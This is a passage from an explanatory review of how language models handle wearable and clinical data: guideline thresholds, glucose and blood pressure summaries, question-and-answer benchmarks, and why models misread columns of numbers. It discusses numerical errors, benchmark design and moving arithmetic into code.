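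The prompt for the overall summary left out these categories and mentioned only WHO. Since the dashboard displayed both kinds of summary, a patient averaging 133/82 could be described as having stage 1 hypertension in one box and acceptable blood pressure in another, even if the model followed its instructions each time. One clinician in the study noticed a summary with the wrong blood pressure stage, but it is not clear that the prompt's wording caused the error. When Pakianathan and colleagues later checked the summaries' accuracy, they checked averages and ranges but not how the summaries applied guidelines, so their results give no error rate for thresholds.

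Healey and colleagues found an error more directly linked to the prompt. They uploaded 14 days of simulated glucose data for each of ten patients with type 1 diabetes to ChatGPT, where GPT-4 could write and run code, and asked for ten standard metrics. GPT-4 calculated nine of them correctly for every patient. The tenth, the percentage of time above 180 mg/dL, was wrong for four patients because GPT-4 left out the time above 250 mg/dL.

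The prompt correctly gave the range as above 180, but also called it "level 1". That label used to cover everything above 180, but under newer definitions it covers only 181 to 250. Healey and colleagues think the label probably caused the mistake. If a patient spent 30% of the time above 180, including 8% above 250, the same mistake would leave out that 8%, the most dangerous readings, and give 22%. The patient would then wrongly appear to meet the target of less than 25%.

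GPT-4 gave the correct figure for the other six patients with the same prompt, so a developer who tested the prompt on a single patient could easily have concluded that it worked.

A safer prompt would spell out the calculation. For adult activity, it could tell the model to add the moderate minutes to twice the vigorous minutes from Monday to Sunday, and to answer "met" if the total is at least 150. If the total is lower and a day is missing, the answer should be "unknown". The prompt should also state that WHO sets no numerical limit for sedentary time. With these instructions, the model doesn't have to infer the rule, but it can still get the arithmetic wrong.

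### Tests of models on cut-offs

Models seem to do well when they receive a single number and a familiar rule. *T2D-Bench* (Farahani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, on 100 short patient descriptions. Code checked whether each answer contained the identifiers of the guideline rules or biological mechanisms the case required. Both models passed all 23 cases about diagnostic cut-offs for laboratory values and all 23 about whether poor kidney function ruled out a drug.

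Both models failed all 30 cases that combined two lifestyle factors, such as short sleep and a high-sugar diet. This result overstates the models' errors. In one case, GPT-4o-mini gave a plausible explanation of a fasting glucose of 128 mg/dL but failed because it left out required identifiers, including one for raised cortisol. The perfect results are also limited evidence, because an answer passed if it contained the right rule, and the code did not separately check the verdict. Each case also included the laboratory value, so the models did not have to extract a figure from weeks of readings.

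Healey and colleagues tested GPT-4's summaries of longer records. After calculating the ten figures, the model briefly summarized each patient's data quality, high glucose, low glucose and variability, and named the main clinical concern. Two clinicians graded the summaries against a standard glucose report, counting one as accurate only if every part was true. Average accuracy ranged from 8 to 10 out of 10, depending on the topic.

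In several of the errors, GPT-4 misjudged how much it mattered that a patient had crossed a cut-off. It called high glucose a "notable concern" for a patient whose glucose had gone above 180 mg/dL only briefly, on three days. The clinicians judged two statements of this kind unsafe, because a patient with good control might overcorrect and push their glucose too low. In another case, GPT-4 described control as "relatively stable" for a patient whose glucose was persistently high. The level may well have been stable, but a patient would probably take the phrase as good news.

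GPT-4 also failed to treat readings above 250 as more worrying than readings above 180, and it sometimes missed brief lows at night. Healey and colleagues had included few treatment targets in the prompt and thought this partly explained the poor judgements. The study used only ten simulated patients and a model that is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems. It is still worth checking whether a summary confuses crossing a threshold with being in danger, because this error can occur even when every number is right.

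Cui and colleagues used newer models and a much larger set of questions. Their benchmark, which other researchers call CGM Speak, has 4,180 questions about the glucose records of 19 people. They generated 2,470 from templates and based the other 1,710 on questions from interviews with three people who use glucose monitors. The models chose functions and dates without seeing the raw readings, and code that already contained the standard ranges did the calculations. An answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the reference answer.

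| Model | Template questions | Questions based on interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 94% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 82% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 75% | 44% |

The second column covers the 1,197 questions that could be answered from the glucose data. Cui and colleagues attribute most of the errors to ambiguous questions rather than faulty calculation. "This afternoon" might mean noon to five o'clock or one to six, but the reference answer allowed only one, so some answers marked wrong were reasonable readings of the question. The scores also depend partly on grading by Gemini 3.0 Pro, which graded all the answers, including its own. The researchers checked 40 of its gradings by hand.

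These percentages measure whether the system found the right number. In the final step, a model writes a reply that may compare that number with a recommended target. Cui and colleagues measured how readable the replies were but did not report how often those comparisons were correct. A reply that correctly gave time in range as 68% but wrongly called it "on target" would have counted as a success. The study is good evidence that code can reliably apply the cut-offs for a range, but it doesn't show how often the model misjudges the result.

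Other benchmarks for glucose data vary enormously in size. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) lists 30 examples for the benchmark in Healey and Kohane's *LLM-CGM* and 360,600 for DM-Bench, which covers everyday decisions in diabetes. A large benchmark may not test thresholds thoroughly, and outsiders cannot count how many of DM-Bench's examples depend on a numerical cut-off because the examples are not public.

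Code can also check a model's text after it is written. Li and colleagues did this for exercise plans, which are advice rather than summaries but must also stay within numerical limits. Their system and five others wrote plans for 400 people with cancer or stroke. In theirs, fixed code compared each finished plan with the patient's safety limits and corrected any violations it could detect. Its plans met all the limits in 98.5% of cases, compared with 75.8% to 85.8% for the other systems. When they removed parts of their system one at a time, removing this check reduced compliance the most.

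Meeting the limits did not guarantee that clinicians would endorse a plan. Of the 80 plans they reviewed, they endorsed 37 as written and 35 with suggested changes, and did not endorse the other eight. A language model also helped to set the limits and assess compliance, so the 98.5% figure does not come from fixed rules alone.

Some judgements about glucose control have no cut-off that code can apply. One patient may spend more time in range than another but also have dangerous lows more often, and clinicians may disagree about which has better control. To reveal how models make such trade-offs, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial models to compare pairs of synthetic glucose profiles in *What do LLMs value?*. Describing a patient's glucose as "well controlled" in a summary involves the same kind of judgement, unless the system's developers have defined the phrase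 in numbers.

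## Why language models misread columns of numbers

A language model that summarizes a table without running code produces an average the same way it produces words, by predicting the next piece of text from everything before it, with no separate step for adding up the column. To average the ten June heart rates, it has to find the right column, read each number and combine ten values into one. To name the day of the lowest reading, it also has to match values to dates. Researchers have mostly studied these steps on plain lists of numbers, using models from early 2026 or before, so the error rates they found are probably higher than those of the best current models.

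### How numbers enter the model

A model first splits its input into tokens, the basic units it processes. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early versions of Llama use one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. A heart rate of 58 is therefore two tokens in Qwen and one in newer Llama versions.

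Step counts are harder to read because OpenAI's tokenizer splits digits into groups of three from the left, so 7409 becomes "740" and "9", while 11405 becomes "114" and "05". The "740" stands for 740 tens and the "114" for 114 hundreds, which the model must infer from the tokens that follow. Writing 7,409 with a comma puts the break at the thousands. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found that commas greatly improved the arithmetic of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the way numbers were split mattered less in larger models.

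The effect persisted in 2025. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add pairs of random numbers up to 100 digits long. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. Many of its errors came from misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways by a few places.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls tokenization the main structural obstacle to representing numbers properly. Tokenization is a weak explanation for errors in daily health data, where most values have two or three digits. Splitting numbers into single digits does not solve the problem either, since the models that did so in Bie and colleagues' test made more misalignment errors overall.

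A counting task gives stronger evidence against tokenization as the main cause. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models between two and 2,000 short items at a time. When the task was to count the odd numbers in a list, the models succeeded less often as the list grew, even though the tokenizer splits a number the same way in a long list as in a short one. The models used to screen the items judged nearly every number correctly on its own, and *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that even small, older models almost perfectly encode whether a number is odd or even.

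### Finding the right row and date

A model relates tokens to one another through attention. Han and colleagues explain that attention gives each pair of tokens a relevance score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the row the model needs scores 3 points higher than every other row. That row gets 69% of the weight if there are ten rows, but only 5% if there are 365. Real models have many sets of attention weights and can learn larger gaps between scores, so this example shows only the direction of the effect.

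Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SepSeq* that this dilution causes errors on long lists of numbers. Across nine models and ten tasks, adding a line break after every 16 numbers raised average accuracy from 51.6% to 69.9%. They also found that the line breaks shifted attention towards nearby numbers, as their explanation predicts.

Line breaks may also have helped by making positions easier to count. Accuracy rose most, from 38.8% to 86.6%, when models had to give the position of the last 1 in a string of zeros and ones. It hardly changed on questions that required logical reasoning about a list.

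When a prompt leaves out the dates of health readings, a model has to count positions in the list to work out which day a value belongs to. In *Health-LLM*, Kim, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote two weeks of readings as lists, with "NaN" for missing days, so a value's position was the only clue to its date. Putting each day on its own line with its date removes the need to count.

Sun and colleagues also used questions that people had written about real weather records, which resemble health data more closely. Accuracy rose from 26.7% to 44.6% with line breaks, so most answers were still wrong. Models also had trouble copying long lists, correctly reproducing those with more than 256 decimal numbers only 14% of the time.

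### How a model adds without writing anything down

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) traced how three mid-sized models add two small numbers. They found that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add them by combining rotations, much as moving a clock's hour hand forward eight hours from six brings it to two.

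Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a similar mechanism that uses several circles. To add 6 and 8, the model finds the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. These remainders fit 14, but also 4 and 24, so the model needs more information to determine the tens digit.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons make answers with certain features more likely, such as those in a particular range. The model usually gives the right answer because many of these rough rules support it. When they fail, it often gives a wrong but believable number.

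Longer sums are harder because of carrying. People add from right to left, but a model writes the leftmost digit first, before it has worked out the carries. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer is 3 or 4 depending on whether the units produce a carry. A model that looks only as far as the tens has to guess.

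This rule predicts that models will get the first digit right 97.4% of the time when adding two three-digit numbers. Gemma-7B scored 97.1% and Mistral-7B 94.6%. With four numbers, the predicted accuracy falls to about 88%, because carries can be larger and more sums become uncertain.

The June heart rates are one of the uncertain cases. Their tens digits add up to 55, and with ten numbers the carry from the units could be anything from 0 to 9, so the total could be in the five hundreds or the six hundreds. It is 593, but a model following the rule would start with a 6 half the time, making the average 60 or more instead of 59.3. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B are small, old models, and larger ones may look further ahead.

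### How errors grow with the number of readings

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) drew attention to how small errors build up when a model has to complete many steps. If each step independently has a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one step per reading and 99% accuracy at each step, a model would correctly total 28 daily readings about 75% of the time, and 365 daily readings less than 3% of the time.

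Bie and colleagues found that this formula often roughly described carrying errors in 2025 models. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that other errors come in clusters. They asked models to write down an answer for every item. In runs with at least one error, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about five wrong items, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 117. An average that high suggests a single failure, such as answers shifting out of line with their items, rather than many separate mistakes.

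The number of items affected accuracy more than the amount of text did. Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences that more than doubled the average length of an item, and success rates barely changed. Adding items lowered success rates in every model, and no model got more than 40% of answers right with 1,000 items or more. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) found that numerical answers became less accurate beyond 500 inputs, even in the most capable models tested.

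Ambiguous questions cannot explain these failures. Chen and colleagues kept an item only if every screening model had answered it correctly when it was presented alone, and each task had only one correct total. In some runs, a model judged every item correctly and still gave the wrong total. Questions about health data are often less clear, as they were in Cui and colleagues' glucose study.

Keeping the tally outside the model's reasoning removes much of the problem. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system that identifies each relevant record and updates a compact running count. On 174 matched questions, it was 63 percentage points more accurate than a Qwen model reading the whole text directly, and 56 points more accurate than a Gemma model. It beat written reasoning by similar margins. The gains may be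 smaller for averages, because the tasks involved combining sets of items rather than adding readings.

Misreading a single value distorts an average less than it distorts an exact total, but it can create a false extreme, as a loose watch strap can.

### What written reasoning adds, and what it costs

A model can break a long sum into steps by writing a running total. For the June readings, it would write 58, 118, 175, 234, 295, 353, 413, 472, 533 and 593, then divide by ten. Each step adds only two numbers, and the model can refer back to the last total because it is now in the text.

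*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit on lists of two to five numbers with up to 15 digits each. The table shows GPT-5's results at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

| Task | Exactly right, lowest | Tokens, lowest | Exactly right, highest | Tokens, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest or lowest value | 98.8% | 20 | 100% | 585 |
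| Mean | 33.2% | 20 | 73.8% | 3,613 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 21 | 34.4% | 19,709 |

Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not confirm that the commercial models didn't use them. Their standard was also much stricter than a health summary needs. At the lowest setting, GPT-5's means were correct to about nine digits on average, but its standard deviations were correct to only two or three. A model may therefore give a good average for a short list but still be unreliable about trends and anomalies, which depend on how much the readings vary.

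In Sun and colleagues' tests, telling models to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy from 51.6% to 49.0%. Training a model to reason worked better. Without added line breaks, the reasoning version of one Qwen model scored 71.4%, while the ordinary version scored 57.3%.

Very long inputs can leave too little room for reasoning. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on counting items in long texts and comparing how common categories were before and after a given date. The date questions resemble questions about trends, although they concern categories rather than measurements. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, most models scored below 50%. A higher reasoning setting helped GPT-5-nano only on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 often tried to label every item before answering, and 56% of the sampled reasoning records contained no answer.

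On inputs of the same length, Gemini 3 Pro gave more wrong answers when it reasoned for longer, probably because harder questions led to both. A year of daily totals would take far fewer than 64,000 tokens, so running out of room is a greater risk with minute-by-minute data.

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues found that language models performed close to chance at reasoning about time series when given no examples. Leading models now do better than that on short lists. Long lists are the larger remaining problem, where a model has to read every value correctly and keep an accurate tally.

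### Why repeated runs give different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and most chatbots then pick one partly at random. Suppose that after "your average resting heart rate was", a model assigns probabilities of 70% to 59, 20% to 60 and 10% to 61. About three runs in ten will then give a figure other than 59. Each token also depends on the text before it, so one different partial sum can change everything that follows.

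Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Answers can still vary on a shared server, because the server may group calculations differently between runs, and the tiny rounding differences that result can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked. A temperature of zero also does not correct a wrong answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

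Sun and colleagues ran each test ten times. On the weather questions, accuracy averaged 26.7% with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. Individual answers may have changed more between runs than this suggests, because changes from right to wrong could cancel out changes the other way.

A model's answers to the same question sometimes differ because the data have changed. A watch may upload a missing day between two requests, or "the last seven days" may cover different dates by the next morning. A test for inconsistency therefore needs to use the same readings and dates each time.

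### When a model can calculate a figure but leaves it out

Suppose a summary of the earlier blood pressure week gives the average of 133 but leaves out Friday's 152. The problem is probably in how the model selected facts to include, not in finding the highest reading, since GPT-5 did that almost perfectly on short lists even with very little reasoning. A model writes what is likely to follow its prompt, and weekly health summaries tend to start with averages. If the prompt also asks for a very short summary, there may be no room for anything else.

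One way to separate the two causes is to give the same model the same readings and ask which was furthest from the patient's usual level. If it answers "152, on Friday", it could find the reading but didn't select it for the summary. If it gives another value or day, it misread the numbers or miscalculated. The direct question makes the task easier, though, because it specifies what to look for.

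The omission may also come from a vague prompt. "Summarize this week" does not specify that one very high reading matters more to a doctor than a steady average. Adding "report any reading far above the patient's usual level" tests this explanation. If the summaries then reliably include Friday's reading, the original request was too vague.

Correct calculations don't guarantee that a model will choose the right findings to report. In Healey and colleagues' glucose study, for example, GPT-4 sometimes missed brief night-time lows. Overall percentages don't show when lows happen, so GPT-4 would have needed to look at the night-time readings separately. It could write code to do that, but the prompt asked only for the standard metrics and a short summary.

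## Question-and-answer tests on wearable records

In a question-and-answer test, researchers give a model someone's health record and a question about it, such as which day had the highest reading, and compare the reply with a reference answer. Code can mark the replies, so researchers can test many models on thousands of questions.

Three large tests of this kind appeared in 2026. *LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses about a month of diet, sleep, activity and mood records from each of 100 people. *HEARTS* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines 16 existing datasets that range from daily step counts to recordings of coughs. WearableQA, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier, covers 16 daily measures and blood test results.

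| | Tian and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 100 people, about a month each | 16 datasets, from seconds to years | 200 people, up to 500 days each |
| Size | 22,573 questions | 20,226 cases in 110 tasks | 4,084 questions |
| Form of answer | Number, word, yes or no, or list | Number, label, time or whole series | One of ten options |
| How the model gets the data | In the prompt or by database query | By writing code that reads files | In the prompt |
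| Models tested | 13 | 16 | 14 |

### How the reference answers are computed

For each question in WearableQA, a short program calculates the answer from the person's own record. To find which two measures are most closely related, for example, it calculates the correlation (a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two series move together) for each candidate pair. It allows one series to lag by up to three days and picks the pair with the strongest correlation. For questions about the data, the nine wrong options include answers such as the opposite direction or a neighbouring period, and the program checks all ten options to make sure only one is right.

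Lee and colleagues then remove doubtful cases. For questions about patterns they found in the data, rather than ones taken from published research, a correlation must be at least 0.5 in either direction and have the same sign in both halves of the period. In a comparison, the right option must beat the runner-up by at least 0.15. The program also redraws the days at random 30 times, repeating some and leaving out others, and the answer must be the same in at least 24 draws. The researchers also remove cases close to a cut-off. Finally, they look for each pattern in mismatched data from different people, and drop it if it appears there more than a fifth as often as in the real records.

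The reference answers in LifeAgentBench are less dependable because its developers filled gaps in the records before generating the questions. They replaced missing step counts with zeros and missing sleep durations with the person's average for that week. For the week described earlier, with only four days of step counts, the reference answer for the daily average would be 4,240 instead of 7,420. A model given the filled-in record has no way to avoid this error, because missing days look the same as days with no steps.

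Scores also depend on the marking rules. Tian and colleagues accept a number up to 14 if it is within 1 of the reference answer, but larger numbers must be within 0.5%. A model that reports four days above a threshold when there were three is marked correct, but one that reports 8,100 steps when the true figure is 8,000 is marked wrong. Kodathala and colleagues allow 2% for steps, so they would accept 8,100.

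Li and colleagues score many of their calculations from 0 to 1 by how close the answer is to the true value. They rescale the values before scoring, but without that step, an answer of 66 would score about 0.95 when the true value is 60. So a score of 0.94 in their results doesn't mean that 94% of the answers were right.

### Averages and thresholds

Tian and colleagues report results by question type, so readers can compare accuracy on averages, thresholds and trends. These are the shares of questions that three of the models answered correctly when the records were in the prompt.

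| Model | Single facts | Averages and other aggregates | Conditions and thresholds | Trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65% | 10% | 70% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 10% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46% | 7% | 52% | 48% |

GPT-4o shows the same drop, from 70% on single facts to 16% on aggregates. The set-up probably explains much of it. Models had only 32 tokens for their answer, too few to write out a running total, and the 4,096-token input limit was too small for some questions that compared many people. Some questions also needed several values, such as an average for each day of a week, and one wrong value made the whole answer wrong. The low scores are good evidence that these models can't average a long list without writing out the steps, but weak evidence of how a chatbot with space to reason would perform.

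When GPT-4o could query a database instead of reading the records in its prompt, it answered 99% of the aggregate questions correctly in the cases where its query had fetched all the data it needed. At most, about a quarter of its attempts fetched all that data. Writing a query for the right data was the bigger problem, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest model tested, had it too. Only 56% of its working queries returned all the necessary evidence, although it had the highest overall score, 59% with the records in the prompt and 56% with the database.

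Models did much better at calculation in HEARTS, where they wrote Python code to read the data. On calculating statistics, 13 of the 16 models scored at least 0.88, and the best scored 0.94. One task was to calculate the percentage of time that glucose was below 70 or above 180 mg/dL. Several models, including the small model Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored a perfect 1.00 on it. The prompt contained both cut-offs, so the models didn't have to recall them.

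The threshold scores in LifeAgentBench need some caution because the scoring accepts counts that are off by one. A typical question is how many days in the past week someone exceeded a given sleep duration. A model that always answered "three" would be marked correct whenever the true number was two, three or four. The rule therefore lets through the kind of error a summary makes when it tells someone they reached their target on four days instead of three.

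### Trends, anomalies and links between measures

Lee and colleagues tested six commercial models and eight open-weight models. Overall accuracy ranged from 19.6% for Llama-3.2-3B to 72.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% for guessing. The table shows the commercial models and the best of the open-weight models, with the percentage of correct answers on four types of question and on all questions involving more than one measure.

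| Model | Shape of a trend | Anomalies | Number of excursions | Strongest pair | All cross-signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 82.4 | 94.4 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.8 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 32.8 | 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.3 | 65.8 | 69.7 | 17.9 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0 | 58.8 | 74.8 | 15.3 | 45.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.3 | 65.8 | 70.9 | 26.6 | 45.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 39.3 | 48.6 | 37.7 | 14.6 | 43.5 |
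| GPT-4o | 28.9 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 6.9 | 36.4 |

The other seven, which were three Llama models, three Gemma 3 models and Mistral-Small-3.1, all scored below 30% overall.

Every model in the table was worse at trends than at anomalies, even though the clean-up had already removed patterns that depended on a single day or a marginal result. The two best models chose the wrong description more than a third of the time when the data had a clear trend and the right description was among the options. Recovery times were harder still, and no model got more than 41.5% of those questions right.

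The trend scores in LifeAgentBench are higher, but its trend questions seem easier and less strict. They include runs of consecutive rises or falls, which day-to-day variation can produce. For example, the June heart rates used earlier rose two days running, from 57 to 59 to 61, in a series with no established trend. Some answers are also a single word or a yes or no, so guessing succeeds more often than it does with ten options.

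Most of the stronger models scored lower on questions that combined two measures (cross-signal questions) than on questions about one. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 45.7% on cross-signal questions and 59.1% on single-measure questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, with almost equal scores, but it got only 26.1% right when it had to predict one measure from another. The best score on those prediction questions was 40.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. A summary that links two measures, for example by attributing a raised heart rate to poor sleep, therefore deserves more suspicion than one that reports each separately.

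The newest of these models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the latest models may well score higher still. Differences between question types may last longer than the scores, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's cross-signal result shows that a new model can remove one of them.

Two low scores in HEARTS are weaker evidence about trends and anomalies than the task names suggest, because the tasks are much harder than finding, for example, the highest resting heart rate in a month. On locating events, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.50 and the other models scored 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.21 for a simple guessing strategy. Many of these events, such as shallow breathing during sleep in a recording of airflow, are hard to see in the data. The one task with daily data was to pick the most stressful of ten weeks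 from records of sleep, location, phone use and steps. Models were right 26% to 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but a specialized model in earlier research reached only 48%.

"Trajectory analysis" consists of a single task, in which the model receives heart, breathing and brain signals from two sleep studies of the same person and must decide at which visit the person had the higher body mass index. Scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.55, about what guessing would give. The data didn't include the person's weights, so these scores are not evidence that models can't recognize a rise in a series of weights.

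### Whether the answers come from the record

A model might answer a question correctly without reading the data if the options or general knowledge reveal the answer. Lee and colleagues found this problem in an early version of their test, where steps and calories burned were so often the most closely related pair that models could guess that answer. The researchers rewrote those questions, then checked the finished test by withholding data from Claude Opus 4.6.

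| Data given to Claude Opus 4.6 | Questions that need the history | Questions about a recent period |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| No history before the recent period | 39.8% | 58.0% |
| No wearable data at all | 42.6% | 13.7% |

Removing the history nearly halved the score on questions that need it, including those about anomalies, which depend on the personal baseline. Scores on the other questions were almost unchanged, as expected if the model was using the right part of the record. With no wearable data, accuracy on questions about the recent period fell close to the 10% expected from guessing.

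The bottom row also shows that Claude Opus 4.6 answered 42.6% of the history questions correctly without any wearable data, when given only the person's age and other details, blood results and figures for comparable people. That is four times the rate expected from guessing. Something in those details or in the answer options must point to the correct answer, so a score of 75.9% on these questions overstates how well the model reads a baseline. The test used only one model, and others may rely more or less on such clues.

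A second check compared pairs of measures that people would expect to move together, such as steps and calories burned, with pairs whose connection shows only in the data, such as resting heart rate and stress. All the pairs were about equally strongly related. GPT-5.4 judged the strength of the expected pairs correctly 63% of the time and the others only 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% and 36%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% and 94%. Only 29 questions covered the less obvious pairs, but the first two models' gaps of around 50 points are too large to attribute to the small sample. This suggests that some models reported what is usually true of people instead of what was true of the wearer. A summary with this error could sound sensible but have little to do with the wearer.

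Li and colleagues found another kind of shortcut in the code that models wrote. To fill a gap in a series or continue it, the code mostly copied an earlier stretch, drew a straight line or fitted a simple curve. Sometimes this works well, and most models scored 0.98 or 0.99 at filling a 30-minute gap in a glucose record. But when GPT-5 Mini also received the calories the person had burned, its score fell from 0.98 to 0.55, though the glucose data were the same. The researchers found that in such cases some models did not use the extra signal, and others did worse with it.

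They also conclude that models barely beat simple baselines at health data, which is harsher than their results support. The best model scores 0.69 overall and the baseline 0.61, but the baseline is automatically given 1.00 on every calculation task, on the grounds that a correct formula always gives the correct answer. No guessing strategy could earn that score. A fairer reading is that models calculate well with code but often do little better than guessing when they have to infer a condition such as heart disease from a raw signal.

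### Longer records, and records drawn as charts

Performance in HEARTS fell as the series got longer and as the readings got closer together. The researchers excluded six tasks from this analysis because other features of those tasks seemed to explain their scores, which makes the pattern look more consistent than it was. The longest series are also sounds and brain waves, while the shortest are things like daily steps, so length is not the only difference between them. The counting experiments described earlier changed only the number of items, so they are better evidence that length itself causes errors.

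Series in HEARTS contain between 60 and over a million values. A year of daily resting heart rates has only 365, so most summaries of daily data would involve series near the shorter, easier end of that range. The decline on longer series would be a concern for minute-by-minute glucose or heart rate data.

Li and colleagues and Lee and colleagues also gave models charts of the data, and in both studies the models did worse with charts than with numbers. GPT-5.4 answered 51.2% of WearableQA questions correctly when each day was a line of text. Other text layouts made hardly any difference, but its score fell to 36.6% when each measure was a separate chart. Adding a chart to the numbers didn't help. On ten tasks with short series, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged about 0.64 when it read the values from a file and 0.54 when it received them as images.

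Adding precomputed summary statistics, such as each measure's minimum and maximum, to the table raised GPT-5.4's score by only two points. These general statistics don't show, for example, how many days a measure took to recover. Letting the model run Python raised its score to 71.3%, with most of the gain on cross-signal questions.

### How the questions compare with what people want to know

Mirhosseini and Sefidgar examined 53,587 test items in eight benchmarks and compared them with research on how people track their health. Their review covers LifeAgentBench, two glucose benchmarks and the test behind the Personal Health Insights Agent, but not HEARTS or WearableQA.

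The researchers sorted the 27,801 items that concerned a person's own tracked data. Of these, 86.6% involved looking up a value, calculating an aggregate or identifying a trend. Adding comparisons and correlations brings the total to 99.5%. Only 0.2% were about the quality of the data, such as whether readings were missing or likely to be wrong. A language model did much of the sorting and agreed with the researchers on about 90% of the items they checked, so the small percentages are approximate, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter.

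This emphasis partly suits health summaries, which mostly contain averages and trends. The neglect of data quality is more serious, because a missing day or a change of device can make a correct calculation misleading. The few questions about data quality were also not connected to other questions. A model might be asked to find the faulty glucose readings, but no later question checked whether it left them out of the average.

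Most benchmarks also allow only one question and one reply, whereas the research describes people who usually start with a vague question and refine it as they go. Some of the questions are ones few people would ask, such as requests for a "std" (standard deviation) or for the calories burned in their last five runs within the past 30 days. A few make no sense, including one about how many days the user had slept for 519 minutes or less "today". Only one of the eight benchmarks covered medication, although people with chronic conditions often want to know about it, and only one covered delayed effects, such as symptoms a day after drinking alcohol.

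Benchmark developers avoid vague questions because they have no single reference answer. Cui and colleagues, for example, label questions that need clarification as unanswerable in their glucose benchmark. But a vague question such as "How was my week?" is very close to a request for a summary, so developers who leave such questions out omit the ones that would reveal most about summaries.

### From answering a question to writing a summary

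A question directs the model to the relevant data, and a multiple-choice question also includes the correct description among its options. A request for a summary does neither. A model that would find Friday's reading of 152 in the blood pressure week if asked about it may still leave it out of a summary, and no question-and-answer score would predict that omission.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of direction matters. In the HEARTS tasks on calculating and extracting features, models averaged 0.90 when the prompt set out the steps and 0.59 when it named only the result wanted. The two groups seem to contain different tasks, not two wordings of the same ones, so part of the gap may come from harder tasks in the second group. Still, a request like "summarize this week" specifies neither the steps nor the result.

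Tian and colleagues came closer to testing summaries by asking about someone's overall condition that week and any issues to be aware of. These questions had no reference answers, so five language models graded the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and coverage. Their own system, which breaks a question into parts and uses tools for retrieval and calculation, answered 70% of simple questions about particular measures correctly and averaged 3.07 on the broad questions. The two scales aren't comparable, and the graders disagreed widely. GPT-4o gave the system's replies an average of 2.51, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same replies 3.68.

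Question scores also can't be used to work out a summary's error rate. A model that gets 60% of trend questions right might write summaries with few false trends because it rarely mentions trends. Its summaries would be more accurate than its test score suggests, but less useful. Another model might describe a trend in every summary and often be wrong. The scores can help identify which claims need checking. Based on WearableQA, those are claims about trends and links between measures.

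Removing borderline cases creates a different problem. Leaving out questions with two defensible answers makes an exam fairer, but people's records are full of such cases. Lee and colleagues would reject the heart rates for 1 to 11 June as a trend question, for example, because the answer depends on the last day's 68. A summary of those 11 days still has to describe them, and "your heart rate is rising" is a tempting way to do it. The week with exactly 150 moderate-equivalent minutes raises the same problem. Verdicts near a cut-off are the easiest to get wrong, so a test without them will make a model look more reliable than it is on ordinary records.

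Kodathala and colleagues keep some of the awkward cases and change the marking instead. They require "unknown" when missing days leave a total uncertain. When the data do support an answer but a careful system might reasonably decline to give it, they accept either "unknown" or the computed answer. Under a similar rule for trends, a model could earn a mark by replying that the June readings show no clear trend.

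## Experiments that move the arithmetic into code

Question-and-answer tests rank models, but they don't show how many errors would disappear if the model no longer had to calculate. To measure that, researchers need to give the same model the same questions and change only whether the model or code does the arithmetic.

### A model that writes and runs its own code

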